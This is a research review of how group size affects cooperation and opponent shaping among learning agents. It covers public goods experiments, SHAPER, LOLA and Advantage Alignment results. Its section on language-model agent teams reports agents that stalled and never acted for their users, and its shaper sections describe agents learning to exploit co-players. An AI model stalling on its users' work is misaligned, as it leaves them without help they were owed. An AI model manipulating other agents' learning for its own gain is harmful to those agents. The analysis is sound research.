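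In their model of large groups with average relatedness R, the chance that a rare cooperator is in a group where at least a share θ cooperates is (1 − θ)^(1/R − 1). With R = 0.05, this is 14% if θ is a tenth, but only two in a million if θ is a half. So a little relatedness is enough for reciprocators who cooperate when a small share of the group does, but those who require nearly everyone to cooperate need a lot. The chance doesn't depend on group size. If each co-player instead had an independent 5% chance of being a cooperator, fewer than one in a billion groups of 1,000 would have at least a tenth cooperating.

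Self-play has an effect on learning agents similar to that of kinship in evolutionary models. When copies of one network control all the players, any update changes every player, so a reciprocator never has to start out as the only one. Success in self-play is therefore weak evidence that reciprocity could spread among agents that learn separately.

Cooperation is easier to maintain than to start. According to *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), some cooperative strategies can resist invasion by any other strategy even in very large groups, provided that the population is much larger than the group and the strategies respond harshly enough to defection. Hardly any cooperative strategies can do this when a single game includes the whole population.

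### Retaliation without a target

Withholding a contribution, as in the earlier five-player example, hurts the cooperators as much as the defector. Sasidevan and Sinha (2018), in *Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies*, consider this a profound change from the two-player game, because players can react only to the combined effect of all the others' actions.

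Reciprocators therefore have to choose between being strict with defectors and being lenient with everyone. If each player fails to contribute by mistake 1% of the time, reciprocators who stop at the first missing contribution will do so after about 50 rounds on average in a pair, 10 in a group of ten and 3 in a group of forty (author's calculation). Reciprocators who overlook a few missing contributions avoid this, but they also let a few deliberate defectors free-ride without consequences.

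Sasidevan and Sinha assume that rational players in identical positions will choose identical strategies, and find that cooperators then always outnumber defectors in their many-player dilemma. But a free-rider chooses differently from others in the same position, so the assumption removes much of the problem it is supposed to solve. Naive learners don't satisfy the assumption, because each treats its co-players' policies as fixed.

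Players who interact in pairs can retaliate against a specific defector. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models groups in which each member plays a separate repeated prisoner's dilemma with every other member, so it can defect against one and keep cooperating with the rest. In the model, dividing a population into such groups increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was small and reduced it when the benefit was large. Small groups encourage strategies for outperforming the co-player, a disadvantage unrelated to whether players can target their retaliation.

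Indiscriminate retaliation sometimes works better in larger groups. Duffy and Xie (2016) study a fixed population whose members are repeatedly regrouped at random and never learn one another's identities. Players therefore can't target defectors at any group size, and cooperation depends on a social norm under which players who have met defection start defecting themselves. If players are patient enough, this norm is easiest to sustain when groups are as large as possible, because more players witness each defection and their retaliation reaches the original defector sooner. A larger group in this model contains a larger share of the population, whereas Boyd and Richerson's model assumes a population so large that any group is a negligible share of it.

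### Experiments with people

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested how group size affects cooperation in two games with US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each participant played once, which ruled out reciprocity.

In the public goods game, participants had 10 cents each and decided how much to put into a pool. Every cent in the pool paid half a cent to each member, whether the group had four members or forty. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants could give up 10 cents to provide 30 cents, split equally among the others. The partner in a pair received all 30 cents, while each of the ten others in a group of eleven received 3 cents.

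| Game | Group size | Participants | Result | Gain to each co-player if one person gives 10 cents | Final payoff if everyone gives 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 62 | 3.9 cents given on average; 48% gave nothing | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| Public goods | 40 | 66 | 6.9 cents given on average; 21% gave nothing | 5 cents | 200 cents |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 41% cooperated | 30 cents | 30 cents |
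| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 26% cooperated | 3 cents | 30 cents |

The larger group cooperated more in the public goods game and less in the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is much stronger for the first result (p = 0.0002) than for the second (p = 0.04). Each game compared only two group sizes, and the sizes differed between the games, so the experiments don't show how cooperation changes between the sizes tested.

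The names of these games can be confusing. Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game has a fixed marginal return of 0.5, so r rises from 2 to 20 as the group grows. Their prisoner's dilemma splits a fixed benefit among more people, much like a public goods game with r fixed. The N-player prisoner's dilemma of Souly and colleagues doesn't dilute the benefit in this way, so it behaves like Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game rather than their prisoner's dilemma.

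Barcelo and Capraro suggest that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, because cooperation fell when they held the cost and the benefit constant. This conclusion depends on whether the constant benefit is the total or each recipient's share. Adding recipients changes at least one of these, and fixing the total isn't obviously the purer test.

A naive learner wouldn't reproduce the positive result. In the public goods game, giving 10 cents left a participant 5 cents worse off in either group, so the learner would come to give nothing in both. One difference was that the same 10 cents produced a total of 20 cents for a group of four and $2 for a group of forty, and many people seem to have cared about that. Barcelo and Capraro's model assumes that people forecast how well the group would do if it acted as one, and then act on the forecast. It predicted the direction of both effects but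 not their size. For example, it predicted an average contribution of 3.5 cents in the groups of forty and no cooperation in the groups of eleven.

Other experiments also tend to find more cooperation in larger groups when the marginal return stays fixed. Isaac, Walker and Williams reported in 1994 that groups of 40 and 100 provided public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments found a moderate positive effect of group size, significant only at the 10% level. Most of this earlier evidence comes from repeated games, in which reciprocity and learning could also have affected the results.

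Differences in what experimenters hold fixed explain much of the disagreement, including the opposite results of Barcelo and Capraro's two games, but not all of it. Barcelo and Capraro cite one experiment that found no effect of group size and another that found a negative effect, although both kept the marginal return fixed. They also cite a repeated prisoner's dilemma with constant cost and benefit in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally. If dilution were the only cause, cooperation would have kept declining in groups larger than three. In a field study of households that monitored China's Wolong Nature Reserve, effort per household was highest in groups of intermediate size, as Powers and Lehmann would expect when the benefit levels off.

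A repeated experiment can show conditional cooperation, in which people give more after others have given more. Someone following a fixed rule could do this without learning anything, so conditional cooperation alone is not evidence of shaping. Boyd and Richerson's model has a similar limitation because its players never change their strategies, and only the proportion of players using each strategy changes. To measure shaping, an experimenter would have to alter one player's policy and check whether this changes how its co-players' rules develop.

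### Very large groups on a grid

The result for groups of 40 and 100 partly motivated a simulation by Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*. Players occupy a square grid, and each belongs to the group centred on itself and to those centred on nearby players. Groups range from 5 to 445 members. Each player's strategy is either to always contribute or to never contribute. Players may occasionally copy another player's strategy, and are more likely to do so if that player has earned more.

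In a well-mixed population, contributors die out unless r is at least as large as the group, in which case there is no dilemma. On the grid, they can survive at lower marginal returns because they form clusters and benefit from one another's contributions. The marginal return they need falls as groups grow, and it falls furthest when players copy only their nearest neighbours. Below the critical value in large groups, clusters of contributors first overrun most of the defectors, but the few remaining defectors then earn so much from the contributors around them that they take over the whole grid.

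This appears to contradict Olson, but the effect of group size depends on whether the marginal return or the multiplier r is held fixed. In two of Szolnoki and Perc's examples, contributors died out at a marginal return of 0.74 in groups of five and at 0.24 in groups of 301. To survive under those conditions, they would need an r above 3.7 in the small groups and above 72 in the large ones. Contributors in large groups can therefore survive at a lower marginal return but need a much higher multiplier, so Olson's prediction would still hold if r were constant.

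Szolnoki and Perc call the mechanism spatial reciprocity, although no player in the model responds to what another has done. A shaper could influence the others only if they copied it. The model is relevant to learning agents that copy successful neighbours, but less so to naive learners.

### AI agents that serve different users

AI agents can also do worse in groups even when no one tries to free-ride. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested language-model agents in 77 scenarios where several users' requests compete for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

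Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments tested. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. Coordinators running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams that could send messages and 7% for teams that couldn't. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Larger teams were also less active. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. This is better described as stalling than as the free-riding seen in large groups, because an agent that never acts does nothing for its own user either. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so the decline may not be due to size alone.

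The comparison with the coordinator changes several things at once. A coordinator sees every request and has no rival agents, while each team member starts with one user's request and must find out the others. Missing information clearly contributed to failures when agents arranged group meals and trips. In each of these scenarios, one user made a special request. In at least 94% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent that request to the agent that placed it, but the request had reached that agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 episodes and 62% of the Sonnet 5 episodes, compared with 46% and 30% in unchanged reruns.

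The study doesn't test opponent shaping. Paliskara and colleagues trained none of the agents, so co-players had no learning to influence, and they didn't measure whether any agent would have gained by defecting. Some failures were also easy to fix with better instructions. In the clinic, where teams had 17 to 52 agents, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when every agent was told to insist on same-day appointments, act on second-hand information and book before ending a call. If conflicting interests had been the main obstacle there, instructions about booking procedure would probably have helped much less.

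## Experiments with three to five agents: learned shapers

In December 2023, Souly and colleagues tested shaping in groups of three, four and five agents. These agents learned as they played, unlike the language models in *Worse Together*. Shapers had faced several learners before, in rock-paper-scissors, but that game offers no chance to cooperate. The study was small and was presented as a short paper at a NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security.

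Souly and colleagues used the N-player prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, with the payoffs given in the background section. Each game came in three sizes, making twelve games in all. Players chose to cooperate or defect 100 times per episode, and each trial had 1,000 episodes. The naive learners were small neural networks with a memory, trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Souly and colleagues added to these groups either a LOLA agent, which estimated its derivatives from play, or one or more agents trained with SHAPER. They compared global welfare with that of groups of only naive learners, using five random seeds per setting.

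### How SHAPER trains in a group

SHAPER learns on a much slower timescale than its co-players. In the version for many players, training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm creates 100 variants of the current shaper by adding small random numbers to its network's parameters. If several shapers train together, each variant is a whole group of shapers.
2. Every variant meets naive learners that are new to the game. All variants face copies of the same learners, which makes their scores easier to compare.
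3. The shapers and the learners play an episode of 100 rounds.
4. Each naive learner updates its parameters to earn more. The shapers' parameters stay fixed, but their memory, a list of 16 numbers, carries over to the next episode.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the trial has lasted 1,000 episodes, while the algorithm adds up the payoffs.
6. The algorithm moves the parameters towards those of the most successful variants, clears the memory and starts a new trial with new learners.

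This kind of search, an evolution strategy, uses only the total score of a trial, so it doesn't have to identify which of the 100,000 rounds raised or lowered it. That helps when an action's effect on a co-player's learning appears much later. When Khan and colleagues, who developed SHAPER for two players, trained M-FOS in a grid-world prisoner's dilemma, it scored 15.5 per episode with an evolution strategy and 7.4 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

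Under the study's listed settings, each variant plays against ten sets of learners in two parallel environments, so one round of selection in the search takes about 200 million rounds of the game (author's calculation).

The memory that carries over between episodes lets a shaper notice how its co-players are changing. Khan and colleagues tested this memory in a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, so that the best response was then to stop shaping and exploit whatever policy the co-player had reached. SHAPER averaged −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory they wiped after every episode. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, wiping the memory eliminated SHAPER's advantage when episodes lasted two rounds but made no difference when they lasted 100. Episodes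 in the group experiments also lasted 100 rounds, so a shaper there could probably learn much about its co-players within a single episode.

### Exploitation can raise the average

The two-player results show why global welfare is an incomplete measure of success. In Khan and colleagues' iterated prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER averaged −0.1 a round and its naive co-player −2.8, while two naive learners playing each other averaged −2 each. SHAPER raised the average payoff from −2 to −1.45, but its co-player would have been better off with another naive learner.

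Shaping can benefit both players rather than let one exploit the other. In the grid-world version, where players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, SHAPER scored 22.4 and its co-player 21.5, while two naive learners scored 5.6 each.

In a group, an exploited learner may still be better off than under universal defection, because it benefits from the other learners' cooperation. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, leaving out the constant that every payoff includes, everyone earns 1 if all defect and 4 if all cooperate. If a shaper defects while both learners cooperate, the shaper earns 5 and each learner earns 2. In the two-player version, the exploited learner would earn 0. A shaper that exploits two or more learners can therefore make everyone better off than naive learning would, though it keeps most of the gain. (This and the later calculations for these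 games are the author's own.)

### One shaper among naive learners

Souly and colleagues found that a single SHAPER agent usually brought higher global welfare than naive learning and outperformed LOLA in most games. The advantage shrank as the group grew, and in the larger groups neither method reliably improved on naive learning. The paper shows its scores as normalised charts without a table of raw payoffs, so it is hard to compare the size of the effect between games.

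| Game | One shaper | More shapers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gains largely by exploiting the learners | Welfare peaks when about a third of the players are shapers |
| Snowdrift | Gains largely by exploiting the learners | Welfare rises |
| Stag hunt and tragedy of the commons | Exploits the learners in groups of three, has difficulty in larger groups | No general improvement, but two shapers coordinate in groups of three |

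The abstract attributes the gain in welfare to "model-based" shaping, which is probably a slip for "model-free". The paper classes LOLA as model-based, because it needs a model of how its co-players learn, and SHAPER as model-free. The results favour SHAPER, and the introduction says that model-free methods do better in games with more players.

The comparison doesn't show that LOLA's approach is worse in principle, since only SHAPER gets to practise before its evaluation.

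In the snowdrift game, global welfare can't measure exploitation, because the players' total payoff is nV − K whenever somebody clears the road, whether one player does all the work or everyone shares it. Higher welfare only means that the road is blocked less often. Souly and colleagues also compared the shapers' scores with the learners', which showed that the learners did most of the shovelling.

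A player that never shovels might achieve much the same result as SHAPER without any shaping, because its co-players would learn to clear the road themselves. Measuring how much SHAPER adds would require replacing it with a player whose policy is fixed. Khan and colleagues ran this kind of control in their grid-world prisoner's dilemma, using an agent that had finished training against another naive learner. It scored 6.3, far below SHAPER's 22.4. The group study compared SHAPER only with LOLA and naive learners, so its results can't distinguish the effect of learned shaping from that of simply refusing to shovel.

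In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's cooperation is worth two points to each co-player in a group of any size, but the shaper reacts less to each learner as the group grows, which would explain its shrinking advantage. The same is true of the public goods game with a fixed marginal return. Suppose that a lone shaper cooperates as often as its n − 1 co-players do on average. A learner that cooperates in every round instead of never gives up one point a round. This raises the shaper's rate of cooperation by 1/(n − 1), which is worth 2/(n − 1) points a round to that learner. The return is 2 points with one learner, 1 point with two, 0.67 with three and 0.5 with four. Cooperation therefore leaves the learner better off in a pair and worse off in groups of four or more. In a group of three, the learner breaks even, or falls slightly short because learners discount each later round by 4%.

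A shaper can use a steeper rule, such as cooperating only after everyone else has. Under this rule, a learner that defects loses the full two points, but only if all the other learners were already cooperating. Early in training, when the learners still choose almost at random, the rule gives them little reason to cooperate. SHAPER's memory allows more complicated strategies than these, so the calculation can't predict exactly where shaping fails.

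### When cooperation needs a quota

A threshold game can become easier as the group grows. In the tragedy of the commons, each cooperator pays 3, and everyone receives 5 if the group meets its quota. The quota is two cooperators in a group of three, and three in a group of four or five. Souly and colleagues point out that players who choose at random meet the quota more easily in a group of five than in a group of four. Among four players, 5 of the 16 possible outcomes have at least three cooperators (31%), and among five, 16 of 32 do (50%).

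However, a learner's incentive to cooperate depends on how often its own contribution completes the quota, not on how often the group succeeds. A learner gains 2 by cooperating if its contribution completes the quota and loses 3 otherwise, so cooperating raises its expected payoff only if it completes the quota more than 60% of the time. The table shows how far random play is from that level.

| Players | Quota | Chance that the group meets the quota | Chance that one player's cooperation completes it | Average gain from cooperating |
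|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 37.5% | −1.125 |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 37.5% | −1.125 |

Random play succeeds and a learner sees the good outcome more often in a group of five than in a group of four, but the learner's incentive to defect is exactly as strong. The three-player game is easier than either, which fits the finding that SHAPER did well in groups of three and struggled in larger ones.

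A shaper can change these incentives by cooperating steadily. In the three-player game, the quota then needs only one more cooperator, and a learner gains by cooperating if the other learner does so less than 40% of the time. One learner can therefore learn to cooperate while the other free-rides. With four or five players, one steady cooperator still leaves the quota two short. If the remaining learners all cooperate equally often and choose independently, the chance that a given learner's cooperation would complete the quota never exceeds 50% with four players or 44% with five, so each learns to defect. In these larger games, two players must cooperate steadily before a third learns to cooperate.

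The group's total payoff in this game is highest when the number of cooperators exactly meets the quota, because each additional cooperator gives up 3 without benefiting anyone. In the three-player game, players average 3 when two cooperate and one defects, compared with 2 when all three cooperate. The group's total payoff is therefore still at its maximum when a shaper free-rides on two cooperating learners.

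Souly and colleagues also report that shapers trained only on their own payoff sometimes cooperated when they couldn't exploit their co-players, accepting lower rewards to avoid a collectively bad outcome. They consider this promising for games about shared resources. The behavior doesn't require concern for others, since a cooperator in a successful group earns 2 and everyone in a failed group of defectors earns 0.

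The stag hunt results are harder to interpret, because the paper describes the quota in two ways. The text requires more than half of the players to hunt, while the formula requires at least half, rounded up. The two agree for three and five players, but for four players the text implies a quota of three and the formula a quota of two.

Under the formula, random play meets the four-player quota 69% of the time instead of 31%. But the second hunter, who completes the quota, gets 6 × 2/4 − 3 = 0, the same as for staying at home, so no player ever gains by hunting. With a quota of three, the player who completes it gains 1.5. Without knowing which rule the code used, one can't tell whether the four-player game was a true stag hunt, in which joining the hunt can benefit a player, or a dilemma, in which it never does.

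### Adding more shapers

In the prisoner's dilemma, global welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell once shapers were the majority. The fraction is rough because the groups had only three to five players, so a third means one or two shapers. Souly and colleagues think welfare fell because shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

Two opposing effects could produce such a peak. Suppose that s shapers each cooperate as often as the n − s learners do on average. A learner that gives up one point by cooperating then gets back 2s/(n − s) points, which is more than one only if s exceeds n/3. Suppose instead that the shapers always defect and have somehow taught all the learners to cooperate. Each additional shaper then replaces a cooperator with a defector, which lowers welfare.

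| Players | Shapers | Points returned to a learner per point given up, if shapers match the learners' average | Average payoff if shapers defect and learners cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 4 | 8.00 | 2.40 |

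Too few shapers can't make cooperation worthwhile for the learners, and too many leave few learners to cooperate. An exploitative shaper falls between these extremes because it has to return enough to keep the learners cooperating but keeps the rest. The agreement between n/3 and the observed peak may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that the trained shapers followed anything like the matching rule.

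As the number of shapers grows, the learners' payoffs fall faster than the average payoff. With five players and one defecting shaper, each cooperating learner earns 6. With four such shapers, the only learner earns 0, less than the 1 it would earn if everyone defected. It has no other learners to benefit from, so it is in the same position as the exploited player in a two-player game.

Snowdrift showed the opposite trend, with welfare rising as shapers replaced learners. Souly and colleagues explain that additional shapers make it easier to settle which naive learner shovels. If three players refuse to shovel and two learners remain, each learner may wait for the other, and the road sometimes stays blocked. If four players refuse, the only remaining learner cannot rely on anyone else to shovel, and shovelling alone is better than being stuck. Global welfare is then at its maximum, although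 one player does all the shovelling.

Adding shapers did not generally help in the stag hunt or the tragedy of the commons. Two shapers did coordinate in groups of three, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Since the quota is two, the naive learner must have cooperated too. In the tragedy of the commons, this outcome gives the defecting shaper a payoff of 5 and the other two players 2 each. Coordination failed with more players or more shapers.

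That failure is surprising, because three shapers could fill the quota by themselves in any of these games. If all three always cooperated in the tragedy of the commons, each would earn 2 instead of 0, whatever the learners did. Success was therefore possible under these payoffs, and the shapers probably failed because of how they learned.

### Shapers that always train together

The evolution strategy tests shapers in fixed groups, whose members never play with members of other groups, and selects the most successful groups. This could hide a conflict between the shapers. If a group's success is its members' total payoff, a shaper has no incentive to leave the sacrifices to its partners, because a sacrifice that benefits them also makes its own parameters more likely to be selected. In the three-player tragedy of the commons, selection would then not depend on which shaper earned 2 and which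 earned 5. Two separately trained shapers would each do better as the one that earns 5, and if both defected, the group would fail.

Souly and colleagues don't say how they measure a group's success. Their pseudocode keeps one running total of rewards, and it isn't clear from the pseudocode whether each shaper has its own total. Elsewhere, they write that shaping methods maximise only their own reward.

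The shapers' failure to coordinate in larger groups makes it seem more likely that they were scored individually than jointly. Suppose that three shapers begin by cooperating half the time, the quota is three, and the learners have already learned to defect. If one shaper raises its rate of cooperation to 60%, its own payoff falls by 0.175 a round, but the three shapers' total rises by 0.075. Selection on individual payoffs would therefore favour defection, while selection on the total would favour cooperation. But the push towards cooperation under joint scoring is weak, and it reverses if all three cooperate less than about 45% of the time, so an unlucky start could also explain the failure.

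Even when scored individually, shapers can coordinate more easily in fixed groups than among strangers. Each shaper meets the same partners throughout training, so one can specialise in cooperating and another in defecting. Two shapers from different groups might both have learned the same role.

Two-player results suggest that changing a shaper's partner can greatly affect the scores. Khan and colleagues trained several kinds of shaper against naive learners, then paired them with one another in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER agents scored 16.5 each when they played each other. When SHAPER played M-FOS, SHAPER scored 7.3 and M-FOS scored 5.1, hardly better than two naive learners. A similar test in larger groups would combine shapers trained in different runs.

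A harder test would add a shaper trained to exploit the others. Lee and colleagues did something similar for two players, repeatedly training exploiters against their update rule and then training the rule against those exploiters. But when the rule played against a copy of itself, they credited both copies with the average of the two payoffs, which removes the conflict between them, as joint scoring would in a group of shapers.

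### Why more players make shaping harder to learn

A shaper has to learn how its co-players learn, so it has more to learn when there are more of them. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied a simplified version of M-FOS that stores a value for every combination of situation and action in a table. They proved an upper bound on how many steps the shaper spends on clearly inferior behaviour before it gets close to the best policy against naive learners, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of agents.

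When the shaper relies on a record of past play, the main factor in the bound is (|S||A|)^(2nh), where |S| is the number of states in the game, |A| the number of actions, n the number of agents and h the number of rounds in the record. With one state and two actions, this factor equals 4^(nh). If the record covers four rounds, adding one agent multiplies the bound by 256, and going from three agents to five multiplies it by 65,536.

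Fung and colleagues tested the prediction for longer records in matching pennies, and their results agreed with it. But they didn't vary the number of players, and their algorithm needed so much memory that they couldn't run it on the more complex games from the original M-FOS study. The bound is only an upper limit for one tabular algorithm. SHAPER compresses its experience into 16 numbers and may need far less practice, although the compression may discard information that SHAPER needs in a larger group.

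Like the rock-paper-scissors results, the group experiments don't show why a shaper might do worse in a larger group. It might have less influence, so that no strategy would work better, or the search might have missed a better strategy. Going from three players to five raises the number of possible outcomes per round from 8 to 32, but the paper lists only one memory size and one population size for the search. Training larger networks for longer would help to distinguish these explanations. If performance stayed the same, loss of influence would be the more likely one.

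Few researchers have followed up the result with learned shapers. *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (Willi, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of SHAPER's developers, cites only the study by Souly and colleagues for the extension beyond two agents. Willi also identifies two limitations of SHAPER that matter more in a mixed group. SHAPER needs to train with co-players that learn in much the same way as those it will meet later, and its developers evaluated it mainly against naive learners. A shaper in a group of unfamiliar agents would have to handle several kinds of learner at once, possibly including other shapers.

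Software for larger tests already exists in *Pax*, an open-source package from UCL DARK, a research lab at University College London. It includes matrix games for any number of players and a many-player version of STORM, the family of grid-world games that includes the coin-collecting prisoner's dilemma. Souly and colleagues proposed STORM as the next step because its players see only part of the grid and need many moves to cooperate or defect. In later experiments with a different method, Advantage Alignment, shaping's advantage increased with group size, so shaping doesn't always lose its advantage in larger groups.

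## Experiments with seven or more agents: Advantage Alignment

Two later experiments tried shaping in groups of seven or more agents, using Advantage Alignment, the rule that Duque and colleagues distilled from LOQA. The method did well in both, and in one it kept doing well as the group grew, whereas SHAPER's benefit shrank between three and five players. It is less clear that the agents succeeded by shaping one another, because the way they trained may have helped them for other reasons.

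### The rule for two players

An agent's advantage is the difference between its expected return after a round's moves and its average expected return. Those moves include its co-players' moves, so an agent's advantage may be positive because of what another agent did.

An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Duque and colleagues add a second term. They make LOQA's assumption about the co-player precise: it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from that action and β measures how strongly it favours better actions. The shaper therefore wants choices that helped it to pay off for the co-player, and choices that harmed it to prove costly. Adding this up over all earlier rounds gives

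A₁* = A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of player 1's past advantages) × A₂.

Player 1 then learns from A₁* instead of A₁. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The formula can be used in PPO, the algorithm that trained the naive learners in the previous section. The formula is approximate because it ignores the factor that makes the co-player's probabilities add up to one. In practice, researchers tune β like any other weight, and they set it to 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3 in a negotiation game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to language models.

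Duque and colleagues also prove that the rule preserves Nash equilibria, because the added term is zero there. This includes bad equilibria. If everyone always defects, no round ever turns out better or worse than expected, so all advantages are zero and so is the added term. Advantage Alignment therefore can't move a group out of universal defection and has to steer it elsewhere earlier in training.

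### One multiplier for the whole group

With n players, agent i replaces its advantage in round t with

Aᵢ,ₜ* = Aᵢ,ₜ + βγ (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ,ₖ) (Σⱼ Aⱼ,ₜ),

where k runs over all earlier rounds and j over all co-players. The first bracket is a single number that measures how well things have gone for agent i, whoever was responsible. The second is the co-players' combined advantage in the present round. The rule therefore rewards or punishes the group as a whole and does not single out a defector. An action that takes 5 from one co-player and gives 5 to another adds nothing to the sum.

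A public goods game with three players shows the consequences. (This example and the other public goods calculations in this section are this report's own.) Each player contributes 10 or nothing, and r = 1.8, so contributing loses a player 4 and gives each co-player 6. In this example, everyone has been contributing at random half the time, and player 1 contributed in the last round. Compared with the average, contributing again gives player 1 an advantage of −2 and each co-player an advantage of +3, or +6 for the two co-players together. For simplicity, only the last round counts, with a weight of 0.1.

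| Co-players who contributed last round | Player 1's past advantage | Adjusted advantage of contributing now |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +4 | −2 + 0.1 × 4 × 6 = +0.4 |
| One | −2 | −2 − 0.1 × 2 × 6 = −3.2 |
| Neither | −8 | −2 − 0.1 × 8 × 6 = −6.8 |

A naive learner would have −2 in every row and would learn to stop contributing. Player 1 learns to contribute more often after rounds in which both co-players did, and less often after other rounds. The middle row is the same whichever co-player contributed. When player 1 then withholds its contribution, the free-rider and the player who had just helped it each lose 6.

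Rewards are just as poorly targeted. When player 1 contributes because one co-player did, that co-player receives only 1/(n − 1) of the benefit to the co-players, which is half with three players and a ninth with ten. Advantage Alignment counts the whole benefit, including the part that goes to the other co-players, whereas LOLA's shaping term counts only the part that gives a co-player an incentive. With r fixed at 1.6, going from two players to ten cut LOLA's term by a factor of 25 in the two-round game. In a similar calculation with random contributions, Advantage Alignment's pull towards reciprocity falls only by a factor of 2.8. Agents that use Advantage Alignment in a large group can therefore keep learning to reciprocate even when their reciprocity hardly influences any individual.

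### Seven agents and six bushes

Commons Harvest Open is part of Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents. Seven agents move around a map with six apple bushes, and each apple they eat is worth one point. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all when none do, so every agent has reason to leave some apples on the bush, but also to eat quickly before the others strip it. The agents see only their immediate surroundings, as raw pixels, and can "zap" each other.

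Duque and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds, chose the best one and evaluated it 100 times. In the evaluation, five copies of the chosen agent shared the map with two exploiters, which had learned to harvest greedily. The score is the average return of the five copies on a scale where random play scores 0.

| Method | First scenario | Second scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
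| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| ACB, prosocial version | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| V-MPO | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| ACB | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Exploiter | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| OPRE | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| OPRE, prosocial version | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ACB, V-MPO and OPRE are other reinforcement learning methods, and the prosocial versions encourage cooperation. The upper end of the scale is unclear because the exploiter is supposed to define it, and so should score 1, but averages 0.83 in the table. Comparisons between methods are safer, and Advantage Alignment's average was about 1.7 times PPO's.

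This is a large gap, but the best of ten seeds shows what the method can achieve, not what a typical run achieves. The score also leaves out the two exploiters, so it doesn't measure global welfare. The test shows that training with the rule produced a good policy for playing alongside exploiters, but it can't show any agent shaping another's learning, because no agent learned during the evaluation.

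In the winning policy, each agent guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and ate the apples there with moderate restraint. With six bushes for seven agents, this comes close to dividing the commons into private plots. An agent that keeps others out gets most of the benefit of its own restraint, so it has to influence only the few co-players that come near its bush instead of all six. Zapping also hits one intruder at a time, so the environment provided the targeted punishment that the rule lacks.

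The weight β determined which policy emerged. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as possible. Bush-guarding appeared at β = 1. At β = 2, most agents rotated along fixed paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush, which gave the highest group return of the three policies. But greedy agents could exploit this policy, and it did poorly in the evaluation.

Summed-reward training, in which each agent maximises the total reward of the group, may have failed for the same reason. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues found that summed-reward agents did well with one another but kept cooperating with selfish PPO agents that exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves but stopped cooperating with opponents that always defected. In Commons Harvest, however, the prosocial version of ACB did as well as selfish PPO, so a prosocial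 objective was not always a disadvantage.

### Companies and investors

The Commons Harvest experiments used only one group size, so the evidence about what happens as groups grow comes from InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate risk. Each year, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on mitigation, and investors decide which companies to fund. Mitigation protects every company by making extreme heat, heavy rain and drought less likely, but each company pays for its own. The default game has five companies and three investors.

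*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, published in February 2026 by a team that includes several of the same researchers, first examines whether this game is a dilemma. It hardly was at the original settings, where even investors that cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental and social ratings ended with much the same total wealth as selfish ones. For a simplified version, the researchers proved that mitigation within some range of effectiveness benefits the companies as a group but does not repay the company that buys it. After trying factors of 50, 70 and 100, they made mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original.

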